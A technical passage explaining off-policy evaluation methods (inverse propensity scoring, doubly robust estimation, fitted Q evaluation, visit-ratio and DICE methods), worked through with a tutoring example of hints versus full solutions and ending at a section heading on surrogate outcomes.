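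We assume one decision per student, because a sequence of decisions makes the problem much harder. Write $x$ for the context (whatever the program knows about the student when it acts), $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ for the logging policy's probability of action $a$, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the new policy's. If $q(x,a)$ is the expected reward, the value of the new policy is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, q(x,a)\Big]$$

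Estimating this from old records generally requires three conditions:

- The analyst knows the logging policy's probabilities or can estimate them.
- The logging policy sometimes took every action that the new policy would take in the same context. This is *overlap*.
- Nothing outside the records influenced both the action and the outcome. Statisticians call such a hidden common cause an unobserved *confounder*.

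Off-policy evaluation also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on her own action, as Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) point out in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. This assumption fails on social platforms, and it would fail at a school where students share the full solutions.

### Predicting the outcomes

The *direct method* fits a model $\hat q(x,a)$ of the outcome and averages its predictions over the new policy's choices:

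$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)$$

Suppose the school has 1,000 records that match the true rates exactly. Of the 800 students who got hints, 480 passed, and of the 200 who got solutions, 88 passed. The fitted pass rates are 60% and 44%, so the estimate for the new policy is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.44 = 47.2%, the correct answer.

In practice, there are too many contexts to compute a separate pass rate for each, so the model has to generalise. It fits best where there are the most records. Four fifths of the school's records are about hints, but the new policy chooses solutions four fifths of the time. A crude model that ignored the kind of help would predict a 56.8% pass rate for everyone, so it would give every policy the same value.

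### Reweighting the records

*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) needs no model of the outcome. It multiplies each reward by an *importance weight*, the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

The logging policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, so the expected value of one term is

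$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,q(x,a)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big] = V(\pi)$$

The logging probability cancels, provided that it isn't zero for an action the new policy would take.

In the example, a hint has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and a full solution has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The 480 passes after a hint count as 120, and the 88 passes after a solution count as 352. That makes 472 passes per thousand students, or 47.2% again.

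IPS depends on the logging probabilities instead of an outcome model. If the school had lost the program's settings and assumed an even split between hints and solutions, the weights would be 0.4 and 1.6, and the estimate would be 33.3%. The school could detect this mistake by averaging the weights. The average should be 1, as Swaminathan and Joachims note in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, but here it is 0.64.

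### Using both

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct method's prediction and uses the weights only to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

To see why one correct part is enough, write $\Delta = \hat q - q$ for the error of the outcome model, and $\varrho = \pi_0/\hat\pi_0$ for the true logging probability divided by the one the analyst uses. On average, the prediction is off by $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]$, where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over contexts and the new policy's choices. The correction averages $-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\varrho\,\Delta]$. Adding the two gives

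$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(1-\varrho)\,\Delta\big]$$

The bias is a product of two errors, so it is zero if either the outcome model is right ($\Delta = 0$) or the probabilities are right ($\varrho = 1$). The proof treats both estimates as fixed in advance, so analysts usually fit the outcome model on a separate part of the records.

The table applies the two mistakes above, the outcome model that ignores the kind of help and the assumed even split.

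| | Direct method | IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 47.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Outcome model wrong | 56.8% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Probabilities wrong | 47.2% | 33.3% | 47.2% |
| Both wrong | 56.8% | 33.3% | 53.7% |

The doubly robust estimate is the closest in the last row, but this is not guaranteed. If the analyst believes an action had a probability of 5% when it really had 20%, then $\varrho = 4$, and the estimator's error for that action is three times as large as the outcome model's and in the opposite direction.

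Dudík and colleagues compared the three methods on nine public classification datasets. For each example, they picked one answer at random and hid whether any other answer would have been right. Because the datasets included the right answers, they could check every estimate against the truth. The direct method had a large bias on these data, while IPS and the doubly robust estimator had none, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than the IPS estimates. The test favoured weighting, because the logging probabilities were known exactly and the outcome model was a simple linear one.

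### The price of large weights

An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any one set of records. With 1,000 records, the IPS estimate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 from running the new policy on 1,000 students. The 200 students who got solutions account for most of the IPS estimate, and each counts as four people.

The *effective sample size* summarises this loss:

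$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The weights in the example average 1, and their squares average 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 16 = 3.25, so 1,000 records carry about as much information as 1,000/3.25, or about 308, records made by the new policy. This number is the effective sample size. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows the statistician Art Owen's recommendation to reject an estimate if the effective sample size is below 1% of the number of records. If the logging policy had given hints 99% of the time and the new policy gave solutions 99% of the time, 1,000 records would be equivalent to about 10, which barely passes.

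The figure of 308 is only a rule of thumb, because it ignores the rewards. Plain IPS is less accurate than that here, equivalent to about 205 records, because the number of solutions in the records varies by chance. Suppose only 175 students had received solutions and 825 had received hints, with the same pass rates as before. IPS would estimate the new policy's pass rate at 43.2% and, if applied to failures, its failure rate at 47.5%. These should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 90.7%.

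*Self-normalised* weighting fixes this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Self-normalising the weights changes the estimate for the unlucky sample to 47.6% and reduces the standard error with 1,000 records from 3.5 points to 2.8. It also keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded rewards. However, it introduces a bias, which shrinks as records accumulate. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that student's result, so on average it gives the value of the logging policy. Voloshin, Le and colleagues, in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, tested 33 methods, mostly on sequences of decisions. They found that no method was best overall, but self-normalised weights tended to be more accurate than unbiased ones. Spear, Komorowski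 and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, report a further improvement, particularly when the analyst has the logging probabilities wrong.

*Clipping* replaces every weight above some limit $M$ with $M$. This works well if a few records have very large weights but contribute little to the true value. In the tutoring example, the records with large weights contribute much of the value. A limit of 2 halves the standard error to 1.7 points but lowers the expected estimate to 29.6%, because it discards half of the contribution from solutions. The doubly robust estimator is much less sensitive to clipping because its outcome model fills in what the clipped weights leave out. If the model predicted 50% for solutions instead of 44%, the same limit would cause a bias of only 2.4 points.

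#### Noise in a late outcome

A better outcome model reduces the variance only up to a point. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, split the variance of the doubly robust estimator, with correct logging probabilities, into three parts:

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] = \mathbb{E}[w^2\sigma^2] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}[w\Delta]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big]$$

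Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward among people with the same context and action. A perfect model removes the second term but not the first, which multiplies $\sigma^2$ by the square of the weight. The third term is the ordinary variation between people.

Late outcomes tend to be noisy because much else happens in between. Suppose the marks of students who got the same help have a standard deviation of 10 on a test that week and 20 on the exam. With the example's weights and a perfect outcome model, estimating the new policy's average mark with a standard error of one mark requires 325 records for the test and 1,300 for the exam. Running the new policy instead would require 100 and 400 records. A longer delay therefore makes the estimate less precise even when every result has arrived, which is one reason to look for early signals.

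If the school fits its two pass rates to the same 1,000 records, reward noise also affects the direct method, through the results of the 200 students who got solutions. The standard error is then 2.8 points, the same as for the doubly robust estimator with a perfect model. Dudík and colleagues' formula for the direct method's variance has no term for this noise because it treats the outcome model as already fitted.

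### Actions missing from the records

If the program had always given hints, every record would have a weight of 0.2/1 = 0.2, and IPS would value the new policy at 0.2 × 60% = 12%. The missing 35.2 points are the passes that solutions would have produced. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that, in general, IPS falls short by exactly the expected reward from actions the logging policy never took. Collecting more records of the same kind or clipping the weights doesn't remove this bias.

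Self-normalising hides the gap by dividing 12% by the average weight of 0.2. The result, 60%, looks plausible but is the value of giving everyone a hint. The old policy's pass rate is also 60%, so an analyst who looks only at the estimate would conclude that the change makes no difference, when it would lower the pass rate by 12.8 points. The average weight is worth checking first.

The same thing happens with a new action. If the tutor could also show a video, no weighting of the records would help, because no recorded student watched one. Suppose a policy showed videos 80% of the time and gave hints otherwise. The records could establish only that its pass rate lies between 12%, if everyone failed after a video, and 92%, if everyone passed after one.

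Any narrower range requires an assumption. An outcome model can extrapolate from similar actions, but the analyst can't check the extrapolation against the records. The analyst can also rule out the new action, or consider only policies that seldom use it. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, use records from elsewhere, such as a hospital that has already used the treatment. They divide the expected reward into one part shared by a cluster of similar hospitals and another specific to each hospital. They estimate the shared part by weighting the whole cluster's records, and the rest with a model fitted to the local records.

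On real recommendation data, their method beat the standard estimators, especially when there were few local records and many new actions. It still needs at least one place in the cluster to have tried the action. They suggest grouping places by average reward, which seems risky in medicine because two hospitals with the same recovery rate may treat very different patients.

### Hidden common causes

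A confounder can mislead all three estimators, even with unlimited data. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, use a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones:

| | All patients | Small stones | Large stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 78% (273 of 350) | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) |
| Less invasive treatment | 83% (289 of 350) | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) |

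Surgery did better for both sizes of stone but worse overall, because doctors gave the less invasive treatment mainly to patients with small stones, who recover more often anyway. If the records include stone size, the methods above correct for this. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the chance that someone with her size of stone got her treatment gives a success rate of 83% if everyone has surgery and 78% if everyone has the less invasive treatment. Without the sizes, each treatment appears to have had a probability of one half, and the same calculation gives 78% for surgery and 83% for the less invasive treatment, which reverses the correct ranking.

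The doctors could see the stones, so this confounder was easy to find. Unrecorded causes, such as the students' ability in the earlier example of a teacher's choices, are harder to deal with because the records can't show how much they matter. Analysts can use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. The marginal sensitivity model, which *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses, assumes that hidden causes multiply or divide the odds of an action by at most a factor of $\Lambda$. The analyst chooses $\Lambda$ from prior belief and calculates a range of values for the policy.

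Suppose teachers, not the program, had chosen the help in the school's records. With $\Lambda = 2$, a student whose recorded chance of a solution was 20% might really have had a chance between 11% and 33%. The new policy's pass rate could then be between 32% and 66%, even with unlimited records. The logging policy's 56.8% falls inside that range, so the school couldn't say which policy was better. The two policies could be equal even at $\Lambda = 1.35$, and teachers who know their students could easily shift the odds by a third.

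*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an estimate when its range is narrow and collecting better data when it is wide. This is reasonable, but choosing a smaller $\Lambda$ also narrows the range.

### Randomising on purpose

If a program chooses at random, using only the recorded context, hidden causes can't influence its choices. It can also log the exact probabilities and give every action some chance of being chosen. Randomising can therefore meet all three conditions, but it gives some people worse treatment. If the school's program had split hints and solutions evenly, the effective sample for the new policy would have risen from 308 to 735, but about 48 fewer students per thousand would have passed the exam.

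When there are many possible actions, a logging policy that randomizes among those the new policy is likely to choose can greatly reduce the number of records needed. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues, the new policy recommended the ten best items out of 10,000. Random recommendations from the whole catalogue needed 100,000 records to match the accuracy of 1,000 records from a logging policy that chose among the ten items with the highest estimated rewards. Using that logging policy depends on knowing roughly which items the new policy will favour. It would provide no records of the other 9,990 items for valuing a policy that recommended any of them.

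When the new policy and the rewards are known and each reward is either 0 or 1, the best logging policy for plain IPS takes each action with probability proportional to $\pi(a \mid x)\sqrt{q(x,a)}$. For the tutor, that means giving hints 23% of the time, so the school would more or less have to adopt the policy it is trying to evaluate. Nobody knows $q$ beforehand either. If both the new policy and the rewards are unknown, Douglas and colleagues show that choosing uniformly at random gives the best protection against the worst case.

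### Training a policy on the estimate

Any of these estimators can also be used to train a policy, by adjusting the policy's parameters to maximise its estimated value. Dudík and colleagues found that, on all nine datasets they tested, classifiers trained on doubly robust estimates made fewer errors than those trained on IPS estimates.

The policy with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high by chance. Suppose a school compares 20 policies, all with a true pass rate of 50%, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 3.5 points. The highest estimate will be about 56.5% on average, but if the school adopts that policy, the expected pass rate is still 50%.

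Training makes this worse because it searches among far more than 20 policies, and the weights inflate the estimates for some of them. Swaminathan and Joachims describe an extreme case, restated here with rewards instead of losses. The contexts and actions are both the numbers from 1 to $k$. An action that matches the context earns 2, any other earns 1, and the logging policy chooses uniformly at random. If no context appears twice in the records, one policy repeats the action recorded for each context, which gives every record a weight of $k$. With $k = 100$, IPS values this policy at 100 or more, although no policy can earn more than 2 and this one's true value is close to 1. Self-normalising keeps the estimate within the range of the rewards.

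Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, also penalise uncertainty. Stated for rewards, their method chooses the policy that maximises

$$\hat V_M(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}}$$

where $\hat V_M$ is the clipped estimate, $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)$ is the sample variance of its weighted rewards and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This favours policies close to the logging policy, whose values the records can establish. It may also pass over a much better policy that the logging policy seldom imitated.

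Actions missing from the records are particularly a problem when rewards are negative. IPS gives these actions a value of zero, which is the best possible score if every reward is a penalty. Sachdeva and colleagues show that training can then choose a bad policy even with unlimited records. In their experiments, limiting how often a policy may choose these actions was an effective remedy.

The simplest way to guard against an inflated estimate is to score the chosen policy on records that were not used to choose it. If the school held back half of its 1,000 records for this, the standard error of the final IPS estimate would rise from 3.5 points to 4.9.

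## Why do these estimates break down over long horizons, and what repairs them?

The last section treated each student as a single decision, but the tutoring program makes ten decisions per student, one a week. We still assume that each hint adds 1.6 percentage points to a student's chance of passing the exam, from 44% with no hints to 60% with ten. The true pass rates are therefore still 56.8% under the logging policy and 47.2% under the new one, but the second figure is now harder to estimate from the school's records.

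### Weights multiply

The probability of a sequence of choices is the product of the weekly probabilities, so a student's importance weight is the product of ten weekly weights:

$$w_{1:10} = \prod_{t=1}^{10} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Each hint multiplies the weight by 0.25 and each full solution multiplies it by 4. A student with eight hints and two solutions, the most common case in the records, has a weight of 1/4,096, while one with two hints and eight solutions has a weight of 4,096.

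The weights still average 1, and the IPS estimate is unbiased. But the mean squared weight, which was 3.25 for one decision, is now 3.25 to the tenth power, or about 131,000. By the rule of thumb for effective sample size, 1,000 records carry as much information as 0.008 records made by the new policy. The standard error of the estimated pass rate rises from 3.5 to 763 percentage points, and the school would need about 48 million students to bring it back to 3.5. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls this exponential growth the "curse of horizon".

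The estimate is usually much too low. The new policy would give 68% of students two hints or fewer, but only about one in 13,000 students in the records had so few. More than 90% of sets of 1,000 records contain no such student, and the estimates from those sets average 16%. If a set does include a student who had two hints and passed, that student alone adds 410 percentage points to the estimate.

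Self-normalising the weights keeps the estimate between 0 and 100% but doesn't make it accurate. Suppose one of 1,000 students had only three hints, about what the school should expect. She would carry two thirds of the total weight, so her exam result would largely determine the estimate. The effective sample size computed from those records would be only about 2, and even that is far too optimistic, because the largest weights are missing from them.

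The damage depends on how much the policies differ as well as on the number of decisions:

| Hints under the new policy | Mean squared weight, one decision | Mean squared weight, ten decisions | Effective size of 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.06 | 1.8 | 545 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 9.3 | 107 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 87 | 12 |
| 20% | 3.25 | 131,000 | 0.008 |

A school that wanted to move from 80% hints to 70% could still use the weights.

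### Weighting each reward by the choices before it

A choice in week eight can't affect a quiz in week three. *Per-decision importance sampling* therefore multiplies each reward only by the weights up to that point:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1}\, w_{1:t}\, r_t$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, and the weights and rewards are student $i$'s. Leaving out the later weights doesn't change the expected estimate, because they average 1 whatever happened earlier.

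If the school counted weekly quiz marks as the reward, the mean squared weight would be 3.25 in week one and 34 in week three, and would reach 131,000 only in week ten. Discounting later marks would offset this growth only if $\gamma$ were below 0.55, and week ten would then be almost irrelevant.

When the exam is the only reward, per-decision weighting doesn't change the estimate, because the rewards in the first nine weeks are zero and the one remaining term is still multiplied by all ten weights.

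### Correcting a model at every step

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the doubly robust estimator to sequences. Their method needs a model $\hat q(s,a)$ of the return expected after each action. Averaging the model's predictions over the new policy's choices gives $\hat v(s)$. For each recorded episode, the computer then works backwards from the end:

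$$\hat V_t = \hat v(s_t) + w_t\left(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

The recursion starts with $\hat V_{H+1} = 0$ and works backward to $\hat V_1$, the episode's contribution to the estimate. At each decision, it treats everything that follows as a single reward and uses the weight only to correct the model's prediction of that reward. As with a single decision, the estimate is unbiased if the logging probabilities are correct, and a good model leaves smaller errors for the weights to magnify.

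The tutoring example shows how little this may help with a late reward. Even a perfect model reduces the standard error only from 763 points to 570. The model predicts a pass rate of roughly one half, but each student either passes or fails, so the correction for the exam is still large, and it is multiplied by all ten weights.

Jiang and Li tested their doubly robust estimator on Mountain Car, a simulated task with 100 decisions per episode. They used part of 5,000 recorded episodes to fit the model and the rest to correct it. With the best split, the estimator was more accurate than plain or self-normalised per-decision weighting for all four new policies. In a sailing simulation with random transitions, self-normalised weighting did equally well for two of the four. Mountain Car is a favourable case because its transitions contain no randomness, so a good model leaves little noise to magnify,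 whereas the result of an end-of-term exam is much less predictable.

### Fitted Q evaluation

*Fitted Q evaluation* doesn't use weights at all. It learns the value of the new policy by repeated regression:

1. Set the estimate $\hat q_0(s,a)$ to zero for every state and action.
2. For every recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, compute the target $y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\hat q_{k-1}(s',a')$.
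3. Fit a new model $\hat q_k$ that predicts $y$ from $s$ and $a$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $k$ equals the horizon, then average the final model's predictions over the starting states and the new policy's first choices.

The target averages over the actions the new policy would take in $s'$, rather than using the action the logging policy took there. In the tutor example, the first pass estimates how help in week ten affects the exam, the second extends the estimate to week nine, and the tenth reaches week one.

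Each regression learns from targets that contain the errors of the one before. If every fit is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the final error can be as large as

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1})$$

Without discounting, this is $H\varepsilon$, which is far better than exponential growth. But ten errors of one percentage point in the same direction would still add up to ten points, slightly more than the 9.6-point gap between the two policies.

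However, the error $\varepsilon$ has to stay small in the situations the new policy would reach, where the school has hardly any records. A model can only fill the gap by extrapolating. For example, a straight line relating the exam pass rate to the number of hints, fitted to 1,000 records, would estimate the new policy's pass rate with a standard error of 7.6 points. But that estimate extends a pattern seen mostly among students with six to ten hints down to students with two. If students with fewer than three hints did much worse than the line predicts, the school could barely detect it from its records.

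The method also fails if the recorded state omits something that affects the outcome. In the one-week version of the example, if the record after the quiz leaves out the kind of help a student received, fitted Q evaluation overrates full solutions, just as temporal-difference learning does. It estimates that 62.8% of students would pass the exam under the new policy, instead of 47.2%, so the school would wrongly prefer the new policy to the old one.

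### Ratios of state visits

In many systems, the effect of early choices fades. A traffic light's settings at eight in the morning probably have little effect on the queues at noon, yet the product of weights still includes every choice made since eight. Liu and colleagues replaced that product with a ratio of how often the two policies visit a state. Write $d_\pi(s)$ for the share of time the new policy spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and $d_{\pi_0}(s)$ for the logging policy's share. Each reward then gets the weight

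$$\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\pi_0}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

This approach is known as *marginalized* weighting. It uses one action ratio, however long the episode.

Nobody has records of the new policy, so nobody can count its visits. But the visits have to satisfy a balance equation:

$$d_\pi(s') = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a)$$

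Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. The left side is the share of time spent in $s'$, and the right side adds up all the ways of getting there. Writing $w(s)$ for the ratio of visits, and setting $\gamma = 1$ for a process that runs indefinitely, the equation becomes

$$w(s') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\,w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} \;\Big|\; s'\right]$$

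The ratio for a state is an average over the recorded steps that led to it. Each step contributes the previous state's ratio multiplied by the action ratio. The state ratios can be estimated from the old records.

Suppose the only thing that matters about a student each week is whether she passed last week's quiz. Of the recorded weeks that ended in a quiz pass, 71.4% began with a hint and 28.6% with a full solution. The action ratio is 0.25 for a hint and 4 for a full solution, so the average ratio for a pass is 0.714 × 0.25 + 0.286 × 4 = 1.32. This equals the new policy's quiz pass rate of 74% divided by the old one's 56%. The average ratio for a fail is 0.59. If each week's reward depended only on the last quiz and the current help, the mean squared weight would be 3.7 in both week ten and week one hundred.

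With many possible states, most appear only once in the records, so there is nothing to average. Liu and colleagues instead look for a function $w$ that makes

$$L(w,f) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\left(w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - w(s')\right) f(s')\right]$$

equal to zero for every test function $f$. The computer searches for the $f$ that shows the largest violation, then adjusts $w$ to reduce it. If the test functions include the new policy's true value function, the largest remaining violation is also an upper limit on the error of the estimated reward, apart from sampling error.

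In a simulated taxi task with 2,000 states, this method was almost as accurate as running the new policy. It became more accurate as episodes grew longer, while ordinary weighting became less accurate. But even the logging policy most different from the new one came from the same training run, 50 iterations apart, so the two probably visited similar states. *Off-Policy Estimation for Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Mousavi and Li, 2020) tested a related method on a toy problem with three states, where its error was small even with short records. Simply averaging the old rewards gave the same error however long the records were.

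#### What the gain depends on

Liu and colleagues' method needs the logging policy's probabilities, and it assumes that one policy made all the records. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, removed both requirements. They estimate the ratio for each pair of state and action by finding the function $\nu$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(\nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]\right)^2\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)]$$

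The first average is over the records $D$, and the actions $a'$ and $a_0$ come from the new policy. At the minimum, the expression inside the round brackets equals the ratio. No logging probability appears, so the records can come from several unknown policies. The derivation works only with $\gamma$ below 1. *GenDICE* (2020) extends the approach to $\gamma = 1$. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines a visit ratio with a value estimate, so the result can be accurate if either one is.

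All these methods still need records that cover every state the new policy would visit. They also assume that the next state and the reward depend only on the recorded state and the action. If the record after the quiz leaves out the kind of help given, visit ratios and fitted Q evaluation both give the same wrong answer of 62.8%.

### When the whole history matters

The exam depends on the number of hints over all ten weeks, so the state has to include a running count. The ratio of visits for a student who finishes with $k$ hints is then

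$$\frac{\binom{10}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{10-k}}{\binom{10}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{10-k}} = 4^{10-2k}$$

This equals the product of her ten action ratios, so the mean squared weight is again 131,000. Marginalizing gains nothing, even though there are only eleven possible totals. It helps only when earlier choices stop mattering, so it does not help when a late outcome depends on everything before it.

Jiang and Li proved that no unbiased estimator can avoid this problem without further assumptions. In their setting, the state is the entire history, observations and actions are discrete, and the only reward comes at the end. The variance of any unbiased estimate from one episode is then at least

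$$\sum_{t=1}^{H+1} \mathbb{E}\left[w_{1:t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s_t)\big)\right]$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the true value of the state at step $t$, and the variance is over what might happen next, given the history so far. The doubly robust estimator reaches this limit if its model is perfect. The standard error of 570 points is therefore the best an unbiased estimator can do with 1,000 students, if the school assumes nothing about how one sequence of help relates to another. The straight line gets down to 7.6 points because it assumes a great deal. The problem also becomes easier when different histories can lead to the same state, which is the structure that visit ratios rely on.

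Allowing some bias doesn't remove the difficulty. Liu and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the mean squared error of any estimator depends exponentially on the horizon. Suppose two schools are identical except that students who get ten full solutions in a row all pass the exam at one school and all fail at the other. About one student in ten million would get ten in a row under the logging policy, compared with about one in nine under the new policy. The new policy's pass rate would differ by 10.7 points between the schools, but no method could reliably use a million records to tell the schools apart. Real schools are probably less extreme, but that is an assumption the records can't confirm.

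A language-model agent is close to the worst case. If every token counts as an action, even slight retraining can produce very large weights. With a mean squared weight of 1.001 per token, the figure for an attempt of 10,000 tokens would be about 22,000. Visit ratios don't help if the state is the text so far, because that text contains every earlier choice. If the state is the files instead, different attempts can reach the same state, but the agent's next action also depends on what it has written. Developers can avoid the problem by running the new agent on test tasks, but those tests don't show how months of work with real users would turn out.

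### Which methods work in tests?

Voloshin and colleagues tested 33 methods in eight simulated environments, with episodes of 2 to 1,000 decisions. Four of the methods used weights alone, eight were mainly direct methods such as fitted Q evaluation and visit ratios, and 21 were hybrids such as the doubly robust estimator. The researchers could vary the horizon, the randomness of the environment, the amount of data and the difference between the policies. They repeated each experiment ten times and compared the estimates with the average return from 10,000 runs of the new policy.

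The table shows how often the five most successful methods came within 10% of the best result:

| Method | Share of conditions |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation alone | 23.7% |
| Visit ratios | 19.0% |
| Self-normalised doubly robust, with fitted Q evaluation | 17.8% |
| MAGIC with a multi-step version of fitted Q evaluation | 17.3% |

MAGIC uses the doubly robust correction for the early part of an episode and the model alone for the rest, and it blends the estimates from several possible switching points. Even this method was near the top in fewer than a third of the conditions.

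Fitted Q evaluation did best when data were limited. Visit ratios did well over long horizons when the computer could list all the states, but less well when the state was an image, partly because suitable test functions are hard to choose for images. Hybrids had a clear advantage when the recorded state left out important information, but often did worse than the models they use in random environments with little data. In Enduro, an Atari racing game with 1,000 decisions per episode, none of the direct methods convincingly beat a simple average of the old returns.

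Voloshin and colleagues also questioned whether horizon length is the main problem. When they started with a short horizon and similar policies, lengthening the horizon increased the error about tenfold. Making the policies less similar increased it about a hundredfold, even though the largest possible product of weights was the same in both cases.

Most of the environments were deterministic, and every logging policy had some chance of taking every action, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how the methods perform when actions are missing from the logs or hidden causes affect outcomes. The team also took each method's settings from earlier publications, code or advice from researchers. A school would have to do the same, because it has no true policy value to tune them against.

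### Rebuilding the missing weekly rewards

Teachers and doctors often get only one combined result at the end, although progress happens along the way. *HOPE* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2023) estimates the missing rewards by fitting one for each observation and action so that their discounted sum matches the final result, much as return decomposition does in training. At critical moments, where the choice of action greatly affects the expected outcome, it replaces the fitted reward with an average over similar moments in similar episodes. It then adds up each person's rebuilt rewards and applies self-normalised weights for the whole episode.

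Gao and colleagues tested this on a tutor that teaches probability to computer science students, using records of 1,307 students over seven semesters. For each of ten problems, the tutor chose whether the student should solve it alone, study a solution or work through it with the tutor. The reward was the improvement between a test before the problems and one after them. They trained three new policies on the first six semesters and ran them alongside an expert policy in the seventh, so they could compare the estimates with real results.

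One of the new policies did significantly better than the expert policy, with an average gain of 0.167 compared with 0.054. HOPE identified this policy and estimated its gain at 0.176. Nine standard methods, including fitted Q evaluation, DualDICE and MAGIC, missed it, and each predicted that some other policy would significantly beat the expert one, but none of those did. A version of HOPE that treated the final result as a sparse reward also identified the right policy but estimated its gain at only 0.094, which suggests that spreading the reward over the ten decisions helped.

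The rebuilt rewards replace a noisy test score with a smoother prediction, so a student with a large weight and a lucky result distorts the estimate less, but the weights stay just as large. If the weekly rewards were correct, the school could weight each one only by the choices that affected it. In the tutoring example, a hint would earn 0.060 and a full solution 0.044 each week, and each reward would need only that week's weight. But the school would have to learn the difference of 0.016 from the same exam results, so most of the uncertainty would move from the weights to the rewards.

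Gao and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the new policy's expected return as records accumulate. In the proof, however, the return is the sum of the rebuilt rewards, so the result doesn't cover errors in rebuilding them. The classroom evidence is also limited. It comes from four policies in one semester, and the best policy's advantage over the expert policy had a p-value of 0.04, which would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing three policies with the expert one.

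Their hospital data, which covered 221,700 visits with up to 1,160 steps each, gave a more surprising result. Products of weights should be useless over that many steps, but plain and self-normalised weighting ranked five treatment policies more accurately than the other standard methods, and only HOPE did better. Gao and colleagues suggest that the weights reduced other errors by more than they added in variance, and they point to similar findings in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021). The hospital never ran the five policies, though, so the ranking used to judge the methods also had to come from old records.

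## When can an early signal stand in for the late outcome?

The methods in the last two sections estimate a new policy's value from old exam results. Once a school starts using the new policy, it also gets quiz results under that policy, the first within a week. To use them, the school has to forecast exam results from quiz results, and the forecast has to stay accurate when the tutor behaves differently.

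### What surrogacy requires

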